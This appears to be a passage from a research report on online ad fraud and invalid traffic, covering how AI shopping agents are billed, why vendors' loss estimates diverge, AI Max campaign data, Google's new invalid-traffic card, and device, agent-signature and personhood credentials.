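People who use assistive technology may have similar problems, but no study found for this report measures how often. Mouse movements helped identify the AI agents in the Munich study, and a blind person who uses a screen reader and a keyboard may not move the mouse at all. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much like the agents that pasted their text. The Munich detectors learned what people do from volunteers who all used a mouse, so they had no examples of real people who don't. People flagged as bots are usually given a picture puzzle as a second chance, but this doesn't help someone who can't see it.

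### Site owners who lose their income

When an ad network mistakes a site's real visitors for fake ones, the owner may lose money that the site appeared to have earned. *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns* (Rijo, 2026) covers a webinar in which Kean Graham, whose company MonetizeMore helps websites earn money from ads, told Indonesian news publishers that Google can cancel "all unpaid ad revenues" overnight and close the account. Graham was promoting a detection tool and nobody had checked his figures, but Google's policies allow both penalties.

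A site owner can receive fake clicks without ordering any. A botnet may visit the site to make its own traffic look varied, or the owner may pay for promotion from a company that fills the order with bots. If the recipe site belonged to an honest cook and a botnet clicked on its ads 1,000 times, Google would see much the same thing as in the fraudster's case, 1,000 fake clicks and $680 owed to the owner. Google's logs would not show who arranged the clicks.

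Google advises owners to study where their visitors come from, avoid unreliable sellers of traffic, and report anything suspicious through a contact form. An owner who reports a surge before Google finds it is presumably more believable later.

Google lets owners appeal when it disables their accounts for invalid traffic, but they have to argue against evidence they can't fully examine. Google reveals the details of its filters only to auditors, so that fraudsters can't work out how to avoid them. An owner could send in traffic reports and a list of everyone they had paid for promotion, but they wouldn't know which pattern had counted against them. Disputes also get harder after nine months, when Google anonymises the IP addresses in its click records. I found no figures on how many appeals succeed.

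Advertisers can also punish a site by withdrawing their spending, and the site has no formal way to appeal. According to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, a mid-sized advertiser stopped all its spending on the news site Salon in late 2025, after Integral Ad Science flagged invalid traffic there. A surge of visits from AI assistants looking things up for their users had caused the alert. Justin Wohl, a contractor for Salon, complained that the advertiser could have refused to pay for just the ads shown to those assistants, since many of Salon's readers were human. Other publishers had seen less of this. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells ads for many websites, called it "more fear right now than reality".

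### When the program is the customer

Traffic from AI agents has grown a lot since then. According to HUMAN Security figures reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026), the sites HUMAN protects received 2.6 times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Products from Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of October's requests. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September, sent 59% of the total.

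Of the October requests, 85% went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled during the month, but total traffic grew faster, so browsing made up a larger share of agents' visits. According to HUMAN Security, 7.1% of requests in August involved users' accounts, up from 6.4% in July, which suggests that more people were giving agents access to them.

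These figures cover only HUMAN's customers and don't show how much of all traffic comes from agents. HUMAN sorts the requests by type of page, so it can't tell a shopper's agent from one that is copying prices.

Suppose a woman asks Muse, an AI agent, to find and order running shoes for under $80. If the shoe shop's detector correctly identifies the visitor as automated and blocks it, the shop loses a sale. The shop needs to know whether the agent has a real customer's permission and whether the payment is good, not whether a person pressed the button. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports that agents logging in and buying things for real shoppers look just like automated attacks. James Murray of Microsoft adds, in MediaPost's *Bots Take Lead*, that an agent can't recommend the products of a shop that blocks it.

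The advertiser's interest is different, because it may be paying to persuade someone. If an agent loads a page with a banner showing the shoes, the woman who sent it never sees the banner. Whether a visitor is human or automated therefore still matters for an ad sold by the view, but it is less clear that it matters for one sold by the click, since the agent's click might lead to a sale.

Even honest agents can make clicks less valuable. Suppose 1,000 people each buy one pair of running shoes. If they shop by hand and each click on three ads at $1 a click, the shops pay $3,000, or $3 per sale. If each person sends an agent that clicks on ten ads to compare prices, the shops pay $10,000 for the same 1,000 sales. Every click still has a genuine buyer behind it, but is worth less than a third as much. HUMAN's October data is consistent with this, with about 45 requests for product and search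 pages for each one that reached a checkout, although HUMAN did not count how many of those visits came from ads.

### Who pays for an assistant's click?

No ad platform or standards body has yet settled whether an assistant's click is billable, and Google's published wording supports either answer. Google's *Invalid clicks* defines invalid clicks as those that don't result from "genuine user interest", and the woman who sent Muse to buy shoes was interested. But the methodology page lists "robots and other automated processes" among the traffic Google removes from advertisers' bills. On a strict reading, the shop owes nothing for Muse's click if Google recognises it as automated.

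In November 2026, Google gave advertisers a new panel on its filtering that shows their estimated savings and the credits they received after billing (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*).

Microsoft also filters bots that identify themselves, and its ad exchange doesn't let advertisers bid on them. For other traffic, Microsoft's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* describes using machine learning to judge "commercial intent", which a shopping assistant would seem to have. Microsoft's marketing is more favorable to AI agents than its filters are, with *Win across all three eras of the web* (2026) calling them advertisers' "fastest-growing audience".

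The companies that check ads for advertisers mostly count AI assistants as invalid traffic, though not as fraud. Azad and Waters (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, explain that HUMAN classifies agents that identify themselves as general invalid traffic, and those that hide or deceive as sophisticated invalid traffic. In February they wrote that agents were not yet a main cause of abuse. Integral Ad Science told Digiday that it also reports declared agents as general invalid traffic, so that advertisers don't pay for them.

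DoubleVerify, a competitor, counted agents in the same way in late 2025 but wants to change the categories. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* (2025) describes a service that checks ads shown to approved agents. Under this approach, an ad view may count as valid even if no person sees the ad. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human* that agents acting for real people need their own measurement definitions. The company would sell that measurement, so it has a stake in the outcome.

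The industry's standards bodies have not decided how to treat ads that people are exposed to through AI agents. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that auditors can't always establish. The Council can therefore call a click invalid without accusing anyone. In July 2026, its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed "human-involved" exposure to ads through AI agents among its "grey-areas". The Council expects to complete new AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on bots in May. The draft covers how publishers can control access to their pages, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for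 public comment* (2026).

In the meantime, much of the filtering still relies on older lists. IAB (2019) describes a method that counts a visit only if the browser's label matches a list of known browsers and doesn't match a list of known robots. An assistant that identifies itself fails this test, while one that runs in its owner's ordinary copy of Chrome can pass it, and the advertiser may then pay for its click. The site owner therefore earns money only from the assistant that isn't recognised. Some assistants now sign their requests so that sites can verify who sent them, but as long as verified assistants count as invalid traffic, a site that depends on ad revenue has little financial reason to want the signature.

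## How large are the losses, and has AI increased them?

Estimates of what advertisers lost to invalid traffic in 2025 range from $32.6 billion to $165 billion. Estimators usually work out what share of some customers' traffic looks fake and multiply it by the world's spending on online ads. They roughly agree on the spending, at around $700 billion, so nearly all of the disagreement is about the share.

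### Five companies, five counts

Lunio sells software that blocks fake clicks. For Lunio's *The Global Invalid Traffic Report 2026*, it analysed 2.7 billion clicks on its customers' ads between August 2024 and July 2025. It used only accounts where its blocking was switched off, so it saw whatever the ad platforms sent. It judged 8.51% of the clicks invalid:

8.51% × $740 billion = $63 billion.

Lunio's definition of invalid traffic includes accidental clicks and programs that copy prices from shops, so only part of that money went to fraudsters.

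Spider Labs, a Tokyo company that sells fraud protection, puts global ad fraud losses at $32.6 billion in *As AI Ad Buying Expands, Global Fraud Losses Hit $32.6 Billion* (2026). It analyzed 6.05 billion clicks, which it estimates cost $6.2 billion. The average fraud rate was 4.81%, according to Tison's *AI is scaling a billion-dollar fraud problem, and you’re the victim* (2026), an opinion piece by one of the company's publicists. In *New Analysis Finds 64.9% of Ad Fraud Comes From Repeat Actors*, the company applied the same rate to American ad revenue of $294.6 billion and estimated losses of $14.2 billion.

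The $165 billion comes from Anura, another seller of fraud detection. EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026) reports that Anura measured rates of 25% to 28% throughout 2025 and called its estimate conservative.

Two other companies counted ad views instead of clicks. Fraudlogix's *NEW REPORT* classes 20.64% of 105.7 billion views as invalid and estimates that about $37 billion of American ad spending is at risk. According to PPC Land, DoubleVerify found a fraud rate of 2.8% in campaigns without its safeguards and 0.6% in campaigns with them.

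| Source | What it counted | Share judged fake or invalid | Loss if that share held for $750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify, protected campaigns | Views | 0.6% | $4.5 billion |
| DoubleVerify, unprotected campaigns | Views | 2.8% | $21 billion |
| Spider Labs | Clicks | 4.81% | $36 billion |
| Lunio | Clicks | 8.51% | $64 billion |
| Fraudlogix | Views | 20.64% | $155 billion |
| Anura | Traffic | 25% to 28% | $188 billion to $210 billion |

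The highest rate is more than 40 times the lowest.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Some companies count fraud that somebody has already caught. Suppose that the shoe shop's ad gets 1,000 clicks at $1 each and that 100 of them are fake. Google recognises 60 and takes them off the bill. A monitoring tool on the shop's website flags 80, including 50 of the 60 that Google caught. There are now several figures for the same 1,000 clicks:

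- Google's count of invalid clicks is 60, or 6%.
- The tool's count is 80, or 8%, which looks like an $80 loss.
- The shop actually paid for 40 fake clicks, so it lost $40.
- Neither Google nor the tool noticed 10 of those 40.

Lunio says its data captures the invalid traffic that gets past the platforms' defences. But according to Google's *About invalid traffic*, Google's filters run after the ad appears and can't keep a bot off the advertiser's website, so a monitoring tool can record a click that Google has decided not to charge for. Google says this often happens. It also refuses to compare its records click by click with another company's, so outsiders can't work out how much of the traffic in Lunio's 8.51% figure advertisers paid for.

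Undetected fraud lowers every estimate because no count includes it. False positives can more than offset this. If the shop's tool in the example had also flagged 30 real customers who use VPNs, it would have reported an 11% rate, above the true 10%, even though it missed 20 fakes.

A company's estimate also depends on who its customers are and where they advertise. Lunio's rates ranged from 6.03% for retailers to 18.49% for gaming and gambling companies, and from 7.57% on Google to 24.20% on TikTok. Within Google's Display Network, the sites and apps that rent ad space to Google, it judged 0.76% of the clicks from nytimes.com invalid and 60.74% of those from oqrsz.com. An estimate can therefore double if the company's customers advertise in places with more invalid clicks than the average advertiser.

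Multiplying the invalid share of clicks by all ad spending adds another error, since clicks have different prices and advertisers buy many ads by the view. Suppose advertisers buy 900 clicks at $1 each, of which 5% are invalid, and 100 clicks at $20 each, of which 20% are invalid. Then 6.5% of the clicks are invalid, but they account for $445 of the $2,900 spent, or 15%. The estimate is too low here because fakes are concentrated on the expensive ads, but it could also be too high if they were concentrated on cheap ones.

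Some much larger figures have little to do with advertising. PPC Land (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that automated programs now make most web requests. These programs include search-engine crawlers and tools that collect text for AI companies, and most of them have no reason to click on an ad.

Fuyao, one of the operations that outsiders have examined, would make about $17 million a year at Falé's highest estimate. It would take more than 3,600 operations of that size to collect $63 billion. There may be many undiscovered ones, and accidental clicks and scraping make up some of the $63 billion. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the largest estimates.

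Discussions of total losses also include estimates of losses avoided. Four American advertising trade bodies estimated in 2024 that industry efforts against fraud had saved advertisers $10.8 billion on display and video ads in 2023. They thought the invalid share would have been about 10% without those efforts, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Has AI raised the total?

Showing an increase requires counting the same kind of traffic by the same rules for several years. The published data series are short, and their results conflict.

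Anura reports the most alarming fraud rate, which rose from 26% in January 2026 to 40% in June. It attributes the rise to fraudsters using AI, but a change in its mix of customers could also raise the rate. If a new customer supplied a quarter of the traffic and 82% of that traffic was fake, the overall rate would rise from 26% to 40% even if nothing changed for the other customers.

Lunio's *AI Max and Invalid Traffic* (2026) covers three quarters and 414 million clicks from 88 retail ad accounts. It found that the invalid share rose from 4.18% in late 2025 to 5.54% in the spring of 2026. The number of invalid clicks rose only 9%, from about 6.6 million to 7.2 million, while total clicks fell from about 158 million to 130 million because the Christmas shoppers had gone. If the number of invalid clicks had not risen, the rate would still have reached about 5.1%, so the drop in real shoppers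 accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Lunio warns that holiday traffic dilutes the rate. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier would remove the effect of the season, but the data doesn't go back that far.

The drop from Lunio's earlier retail figure of 6.03% to the new data's average of 5.00% does not reliably show an improvement, because the samples differ. PPC Land (2026) gives the same warning about two other Lunio reports, which used different samples, periods and methods.

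DoubleVerify has the longest run of comparable reports, and the fraud rates it reports are falling. Its 2025 report showed a 7% drop in fraud, according to New Digital Age, although fraud by bots rose sharply, particularly in mobile apps. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was 24% lower than a year before, and by July it was 41% lower in North America and 45% lower in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These figures come from campaigns that DoubleVerify protects, so the fall could mean that fraud has declined or that DoubleVerify has become better at keeping its customers' ads away from it.

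DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026) reports that the number of fraud schemes in streaming TV grew by 140%, "fueled by AI". In the same data, however, the fraud rate for protected campaigns fell by between 57% and 98%, depending on the region, according to PPC Land. The count gives small and large schemes equal weight, and AI makes it cheap to launch variations, so the number of schemes can multiply while the money lost stays flat.

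PPC Land (2026) points out that Lunio and DoubleVerify could both be right, since Lunio measures campaigns without protection and DoubleVerify measures campaigns with it. This would be consistent with fraudsters trying harder while paying customers are better protected. But neither series separates the effect of AI from other causes. Companies also count many legitimate AI assistants as invalid traffic, so the invalid share can rise as people start using them, even if fraud does not increase.

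The AI-written websites described earlier are one area where growth is easier to attribute to AI. Tison reports that ad placements on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads, grew fourteenfold in a year in Spider Labs' data. Estimated losses on them rose by 533%, to a little over six times their earlier level. The average loss per placement therefore more than halved, as one would expect if AI filled the web with cheap sites faster than fraudsters could find traffic for them. Tison blames AI for the growth, but such sites existed long before it, and the figures don't show how many of the new ones used it.

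### What Deezer counts

Fraud can be measured more directly in music, because the French streaming service Deezer identifies both AI-generated songs and fraudulent plays. In April 2026, it said that AI-generated songs made up 44% of the music uploaded each day but only 1% to 3% of plays. It judged 85% of those plays fraudulent and paid no royalties on them. In 2025, it had put the fraudulent share of plays across its whole catalogue at about 8%.

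As a rough estimate from these figures, between 0.85% and 2.55% of all plays were fraudulent plays of AI music. If the overall fraud rate stayed near 8%, AI songs received about a tenth to a third of the fake plays.

This shows, as the US prosecution of Michael Smith did, that people who fake streams like using AI songs. It doesn't show how much fraud AI added, because the same bots could have played songs by people, as Smith's did at first. To answer that, Deezer would need to publish its overall fraud rate for each year, measured the same way. Deezer also sells its AI-music detector to other companies, and its count leaves out any AI song or fake play its detectors miss.

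### When fake customers steer the ad budget

Fake clicks can cause losses beyond the clicks themselves. Many advertisers now let software, such as Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+, decide where to show their ads and how much to bid. The advertiser sets the value of a **conversion**, which is a purchase, sign-up or other action it wants, and the software bids more where it has recorded more conversions.

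Suppose the shoe shop will pay $50 per conversion and counts both purchases and newsletter sign-ups. An honest running blog sends it 20 purchases per 1,000 clicks. The fraudster's recipe site sends no purchases, but its bots fill in the sign-up form 50 times per 1,000 clicks. The software estimates what a click from each site is worth:

running blog: 20 / 1,000 × $50 = $1.00

recipe site: 50 / 1,000 × $50 = $2.50.

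It therefore offers the fraudster two and a half times as much per click as it offers the blog. If the shop buys 1,000 clicks from each, it spends $3,500 and records 70 conversions, or $50 each. The shop's reports show the campaign on target, but the real cost is $175 per purchase.

The fraudster earns more per click, and the software will buy more clicks because the site looks like a bargain. The running blog may lose the advertiser. At a dollar a click, the same $3,500 spent on the blog would have brought 70 real purchases, if the blog had enough readers.

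The shop can stop this by counting only purchases, because the recipe site's bid would then fall to zero. Fraudsters could still buy shoes with a stolen card or return them later, but that takes more work than filling in a form. Counting purchases only helps shops that sell online. Insurers, universities and water companies advertise to collect enquiries, and they may take weeks to learn which were real. Lunio found invalid rates about 32% higher among advertisers who collect enquiries than among those who sell directly, though the difference may also come from the industries involved.

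Google's filters don't stop all fake leads. Google says it removes some conversions that come from invalid traffic, and that lead quality is a "shared effort" with the advertiser. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads filters miss fake leads*, explains that most of the screening happens after an ad appears, so bots can reach the form. Google recommends a CAPTCHA, checks on the email address, and a confirmation link that the person must click.

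### Evidence that it happens

The mechanism is plausible, but no public experiment measures how often it happens. The best evidence is on a related question, the quality of the traffic that automated campaigns buy. Spider Labs found twice as much fraud in automated campaigns as in others. Lunio's retail study covers AI Max, an optional Google feature that shows an advertiser's search ads for queries the advertiser never chose.

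| Share of clicks judged invalid | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search campaigns with AI Max | 2.46% | 5.28% |
| Search campaigns without it | 3.72% | 3.07% |

Over nine months, AI Max campaigns went from a lower rate of invalid traffic than other campaigns to a rate 72% higher. Lunio acknowledges that advertisers chose whether to turn the feature on, but argues that a simple selection effect is unlikely because the AI Max campaigns started with the lower rate and then got worse.

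However, the campaigns in each row changed over time. AI Max's share of the clicks grew from a third to 55%, so many campaigns must have switched or grown. Switching alone can change the rates. For example, if three campaigns with equal numbers of clicks have invalid-click rates of 2%, 3% and 6%, and only the first uses AI Max, the AI Max rate is 2% and the others average 4.5%. If the third then switches, the AI Max rate rises to 4% and overtakes the non-AI Max rate, which falls to 3%, although no campaign's own rate has changed. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because the combined rate also rose, from about 3.3% to 4.3%.

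Lunio's figures are also inconsistent. It says that the invalid rate for Google search ads rose every quarter and averaged 4.73%. A rate that rises every quarter can't average more than its final value, which is 4.3% in the table. The comparison of campaigns must therefore cover different clicks from the overall average.

An earlier Lunio test on one luxury retailer avoids the switching problem. On 6 May 2025, the retailer enabled AI Max on 404 of its 895 search campaigns. The invalid rate rose from 3.7% to 5% on those campaigns and stayed at about 3.7% on the other 491. This is better evidence, but it covers only one customer, and the campaigns were not randomly assigned.

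Neither study shows the software optimizing for fake conversions. AI Max widens the range of searches, which could bring in more bots even if nobody faked sign-ups. To test whether fake conversions influence the bidding, researchers would have to remove suspected fakes from the conversion data of some randomly chosen campaigns, leave them in others, and compare how the bids changed.

Vendors' case studies can mislead. The vendor Lunio reports that Culligan Harvey, a water-treatment company whose staff were wasting hours on fake enquiries, cut its invalid traffic by 54%, and that the share of enquiries leading to a demonstration then rose by 42%. Lunio traced some of the clicks to a local competitor, and Culligan Harvey used the records to get a refund from Google. The 42% rise may not mean more business. For example, if 14 of 100 enquiries lead to demonstrations, removing 30 fake enquiries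 raises the rate from 14% to 20%, an increase of 43%, with the same 14 demonstrations.

Lunio's retail data ends in June. Google was due to begin moving some older campaigns to AI Max automatically on 1 September, so many retailers will have spent their Christmas budgets with the feature on. Data from that season could show whether AI Max campaigns kept getting worse, but someone other than a vendor would need to analyse it.

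### Who benefits from a high or low estimate?

The companies in the first table sell protection, and their figures help them sell it, because a large hidden loss gives advertisers a reason to buy detection. Lunio also counts lost sales, estimating that a retailer who wastes $250,000 a year on invalid clicks also forgoes about $750,000 in revenue. That assumes the retailer would have spent the money on genuine clicks that sold as well as its average one. DoubleVerify benefits from showing a low rate for its existing customers and a high one for everyone else.

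Each company can choose whether to count accidental clicks or price-copying programs, and which customers to include. Its definitions are therefore worth checking, though this isn't a reason to dismiss its numbers.

Ad platforms earn money from the fake clicks they miss, but they risk losing advertisers. That risk is smaller when faked conversions hide the problem from the advertiser, as they did for the shoe shop. Lawsuits also put pressure on platforms. Lunio attributes Google's relatively low rate to decades of litigation and public scrutiny that TikTok has not yet faced.

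The Media Rating Council accredits Google's click measurement, and an independent auditor examines it every year. The accreditation certifies that Google counts and filters clicks according to the industry's standards, but advertisers can't use it to work out what share of fake clicks Google catches.

Adalytics has been harsher on both. It investigated the network of outside sites and apps where Google places video ads and, according to Lunio, reported in 2023 that many of the ads had played muted in small windows on low-quality sites. It also tested the verification companies, including Integral Ad Science, whose tags often labelled bots as human, as described earlier. Adalytics chooses which cases to examine, so its findings don't come from a random sample of traffic and can't be used to estimate losses across the whole market.

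One of the few estimates that doesn't depend on a vendor's detector uses Google's own count of invalid clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million e-commerce clicks from late 2025. Ryan separated clicks that Google considered fraudulent from probably accidental ones. The Display Network had the largest share of invalid clicks, but Google's search partners, outside sites that show its search ads, had the most clicks that Google considered fraudulent. Because the analysis counts only what Google caught, a network could appear to have few invalid clicks because Google's filters work badly there.

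### What Google's new card shows

On 12 November 2026, Google added a card showing savings and credits to the overview page of advertisers' accounts. Sharma (2026), Google's head of ads privacy and safety, says in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* that businesses can now see both figures for the first time. The savings are Google's estimate of what invalid clicks would have cost if it hadn't caught them before billing. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Invalid Traffic (IVT) Overview Card*, advertisers can choose the dates the card covers and open a more detailed report.

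Some of this was already available in separate places, with filtered clicks in a column of campaign reports and credits on invoices. According to PPC Land, a more detailed report on credits that Google documented in June covers only search and Performance Max campaigns. It leaves out stand-alone display and video campaigns, where Lunio found Google's highest invalid rates, at 12% for display and nearly 21% for video on partner sites.

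The card leaves out the clicks that Google missed, so it can't show an advertiser how much fraud they paid for. Like a platform's count of removed accounts, the savings figure can also rise just because more bots attacked. Google tells advertisers on its help page that an increase means its defences are working.

Advertisers can't check the figure either, because Google doesn't disclose its filters or its decisions on particular clicks. An advertiser who suspects that Google missed something can ask for an investigation of the past 60 days. Google's specialists look at the evidence and report whether any credit is due.

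Sharma also says that Google has reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% in 2026. The announcement doesn't include the starting level or the method. A 30% cut would reduce fake sign-ups from 50 per 1,000 clicks to 35. At that level, the shoe shop's software would still bid $1.75 for a click from the recipe site and $1.00 for one from the running blog.

A credit doesn't undo that kind of damage. If Google discovers next month that all 1,000 clicks from the recipe site were fake, it can return the shop's $2,500. The card would show the refund, but not the shoppers the ad didn't reach while the money was going to the recipe site.

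## Would proof of a real device or a real person solve the problem?

A platform could ask for proof instead of judging a visit by the traces it leaves. An **attestation** is a cryptographic statement, from a device maker or other issuer, that a device or user meets some condition. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it. Companies now offer such proofs for phones, AI agents and people.

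### Proof that the phone is genuine

Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app ask whether it is running on a real phone. Suppose the shoe shop has an app and wants to check each phone that opens an account:

1. The app asks Google for a verdict on the phone.
2. The phone supplies evidence about its software, using a key that Google placed in its protected hardware.
3. Google checks the evidence and returns a signed verdict.
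4. The app forwards the verdict to the shop's server, which decides what to do.

According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), the verdict can cover whether Google has certified the device, whether anyone has modified the app, and whether the user got it from Google's store. It doesn't include the user's name. In the version that Android Developers documents, a phone with signs of tampering, or a server program imitating a phone, gets a blank device verdict.

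Play Integrity works inside apps, so the recipe website can't use it. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, work on websites. The site sends a challenge, and Apple checks that the visitor's device is genuine. A separate company, such as Cloudflare, signs a token, which the device passes to the site. The site checks the signature with that company's public key. CaptchaFox, which sells an alternative to ordinary CAPTCHAs, describes the result as "exactly one bit" of information, namely that the device passed.

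The company that signs the token never sees it, because the device disguises it first. In an example with small numbers, where each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the signer's public key is 3 and its secret key is 7.

- The device picks the token 5 and a random disguise, 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- The signer returns 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The device divides by its disguise and gets the signature, 14.
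- The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. That matches the token, so the signature is valid.

The signer saw 7 and 28, and the website saw 5 and 14. Even if they share these records, they can't match them, because any other token could also have become 7 under a different disguise. Real keys have hundreds of digits. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, built this property into Privacy Pass, the standard behind Apple's tokens.

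A bot in a data centre can't get a token without a genuine device, but it can still visit a site without a token. On its developer page *Challenge*, Apple tells websites to make sure that visitors whose software doesn't support tokens can still get in. A missing token is therefore only one more signal that a visit may be fake. If, for example, 5% of visits are fake, and 60% of real visitors and 1% of fake ones have a token, a missing token raises the probability that a visit is fake from 5% to about 12%, while a valid one lowers it to about 0.1%.

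Phone farms and click farms use genuine phones, which can pass a device check whoever or whatever controls them. If fake visits come with a token as often as real ones do, the token no longer helps tell them apart. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, Privacy Pass only conveys that someone met a condition, and here the condition is about the device.

Device checks would still hurt some of the operations described earlier. The TV boxes in BADBOX 2.0 had no Google certification, so an app that required it would reject them. But it would accept a hijacked phone that still passed Google's checks. Apps can also limit accounts per phone if they can recognise a returning phone, and Google is testing a feature for this. Apple's tokens hide which device a visitor has, so a website can't use them to count accounts per device. Only Apple could limit how many tokens each device gets.

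### Agents that sign their requests

The shoe shop may welcome an AI agent with a real customer behind it, so it needs a way to recognise one. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, lets the agent sign each request on its maker's behalf. The maker publishes a public key on its website and gives the agent the matching secret key. Under IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the agent signs the address it is visiting, the signature's start and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare working for it, looks up the public key and checks the signature.

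A copied signature doesn't work at a different shop, because it covers the first shop's address, and it soon expires. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes an example request from OpenAI's agent with a signature that lasts an hour. The shop can tell which company runs the agent but learns nothing about the customer.

Cloudflare accepts these signatures from "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers, which each work for one company, and from "signed agents", which carry out tasks for whichever user asks. Raman reports in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* that Amazon has added a preview of the system to the browser it rents to agent developers.

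Data-centre bots, phone farms and click farms don't have to sign anything. A fraudster's bot can claim to be a person, as phone farms and click farms already do. A fraudster could also hire an honest company's agent to visit the recipe site, and the agent's signature would be valid. To catch this, the agent's maker would have to notice that one customer keeps sending it to click on the same site's ads.

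Signatures reduce the number of automated visits a site has to worry about by identifying honest agents. Suppose the shoe shop gets 1,000 automated visits, of which 900 serve real customers and 100 are fraudulent. If agents sign 600 of the honest visits, the fraudulent share of the remaining 400 is 25% instead of 10%. The shop can then treat unsigned automated visits more strictly and lose fewer customers than if it were equally strict with all automated visits.

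### One credential per person

In 2024, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere proposed a proof about the person instead of the device. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows its holder is a distinct human being without showing who. It could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that a woman is real and has not already had a credential, perhaps by looking up her tax number.
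2. Her phone creates a secret key and a public key, and the issuer adds the public one to a list. The issuer records that she has used her tax number but not which key is hers.
3. When she opens an account on a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site she holds the secret key to some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. Her phone also sends a number computed from her secret key and the site's name.

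That number never changes for a given site, so the site can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Each site gets a different number, so two sites can't use it to link her accounts, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

This is the only one of the three proofs that limits a click farm. A farm with 50 workers might run thousands of accounts today. With one credential per worker, it could run only 50, so an order for 1,000 likes would need 950 more people. A phone farm with two operators would have only two accounts, however many phones it had. Bots in a data centre couldn't enrol at all. Large paid-to-click websites would be less affected, because each of their many members could hold a genuine credential.

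Credentials suit accounts better than ad clicks. People don't log in to read a recipe, and a fraudster who owns the recipe site has no reason to ask visitors for proof that they're real. The ad network would have to request that proof for every click, and most readers couldn't supply it.

### How many people have one?

The largest attempt at such a credential is World ID, from a project called World (formerly Worldcoin). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. New users install an app and visit an Orb, a device that scans their irises to check that they are human and have not enrolled before. *Prevent Double Human*, a first-hand account of enrolment, reports that the Orb sent the data to the user's phone and deleted its own copy, and that nobody asked for a name. Users can lend their World ID to an AI agent to show that a real person is behind it.

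World, Sam Altman's "proof of human" project, had verified about 17.9 million people by April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is less than 2% of its goal of one billion, and about one person in 450 worldwide. Tinder lets verified users show that a real person is behind their profile. Zoom planned to use World ID against impersonation on video calls, and DocuSign was testing it for signatures. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, laid off staff in June (TechSpot, *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers*, 2026). The World Foundation raised $52 million in July (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026), and by October World was offering its checks to banks (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

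World ID has so few users that a large social network can offer it as an optional badge but can't require it. Fake accounts can go without the badge, as bots can go without Apple's tokens.

### Credentials for sale and for rent

People were buying and selling World IDs before the project's official launch. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) cited a Chinese report that people were buying credentials for as little as $30. The project acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures. According to Gizmodo, the buyers were in China, where the project had no Orbs, and the sellers were in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company said that people had sold verified World IDs, not scans of their eyes.

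The $30 price is a weak guide to what a seller of fake likes would pay, because the buyers may have wanted the free cryptocurrency that the project had promised to verified users. The project itself paid people in Brazil more, about $105 in cryptocurrency for enrolling, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025), and at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo enrolled in about three months. They didn't have to hand over their credentials for that money, but many might also consider an offer to sell them.

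Idena, a smaller network, provides better evidence about renting. Its members had to prove periodically that each was a distinct person, and in return received a share of the network's cryptocurrency. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) followed Idena from its launch in 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. They found that the members were human but that hidden pools controlled many of the accounts. "Puppeteers" ran most of these pools and, at best, paid members to keep passing the test. By the end, according to the paper, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and handed out about 48% of the rewards.

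Idena's experience weakens Adler and colleagues' proposal to make credentials expire or have holders periodically prove themselves again. This stops a buyer from using a stolen credential indefinitely, but an owner can still willingly renew a credential for a buyer who keeps paying. Adler and colleagues do anticipate "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts to AI. Their main answer is to limit each person to one credential, so that few are for sale and owners have more to lose by selling.

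### What a fake account has to earn

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring these systems by what an attacker pays for a second, third or hundredth credential. Ideally, everyone's first would be free and no one could get another at any price. In practice, a fraudster can buy more, and will do so only if each account earns back its cost before the platform closes it. At $5 per credential, an account that earns $2 before it is banned is not worth creating, but one that earns $20 is.

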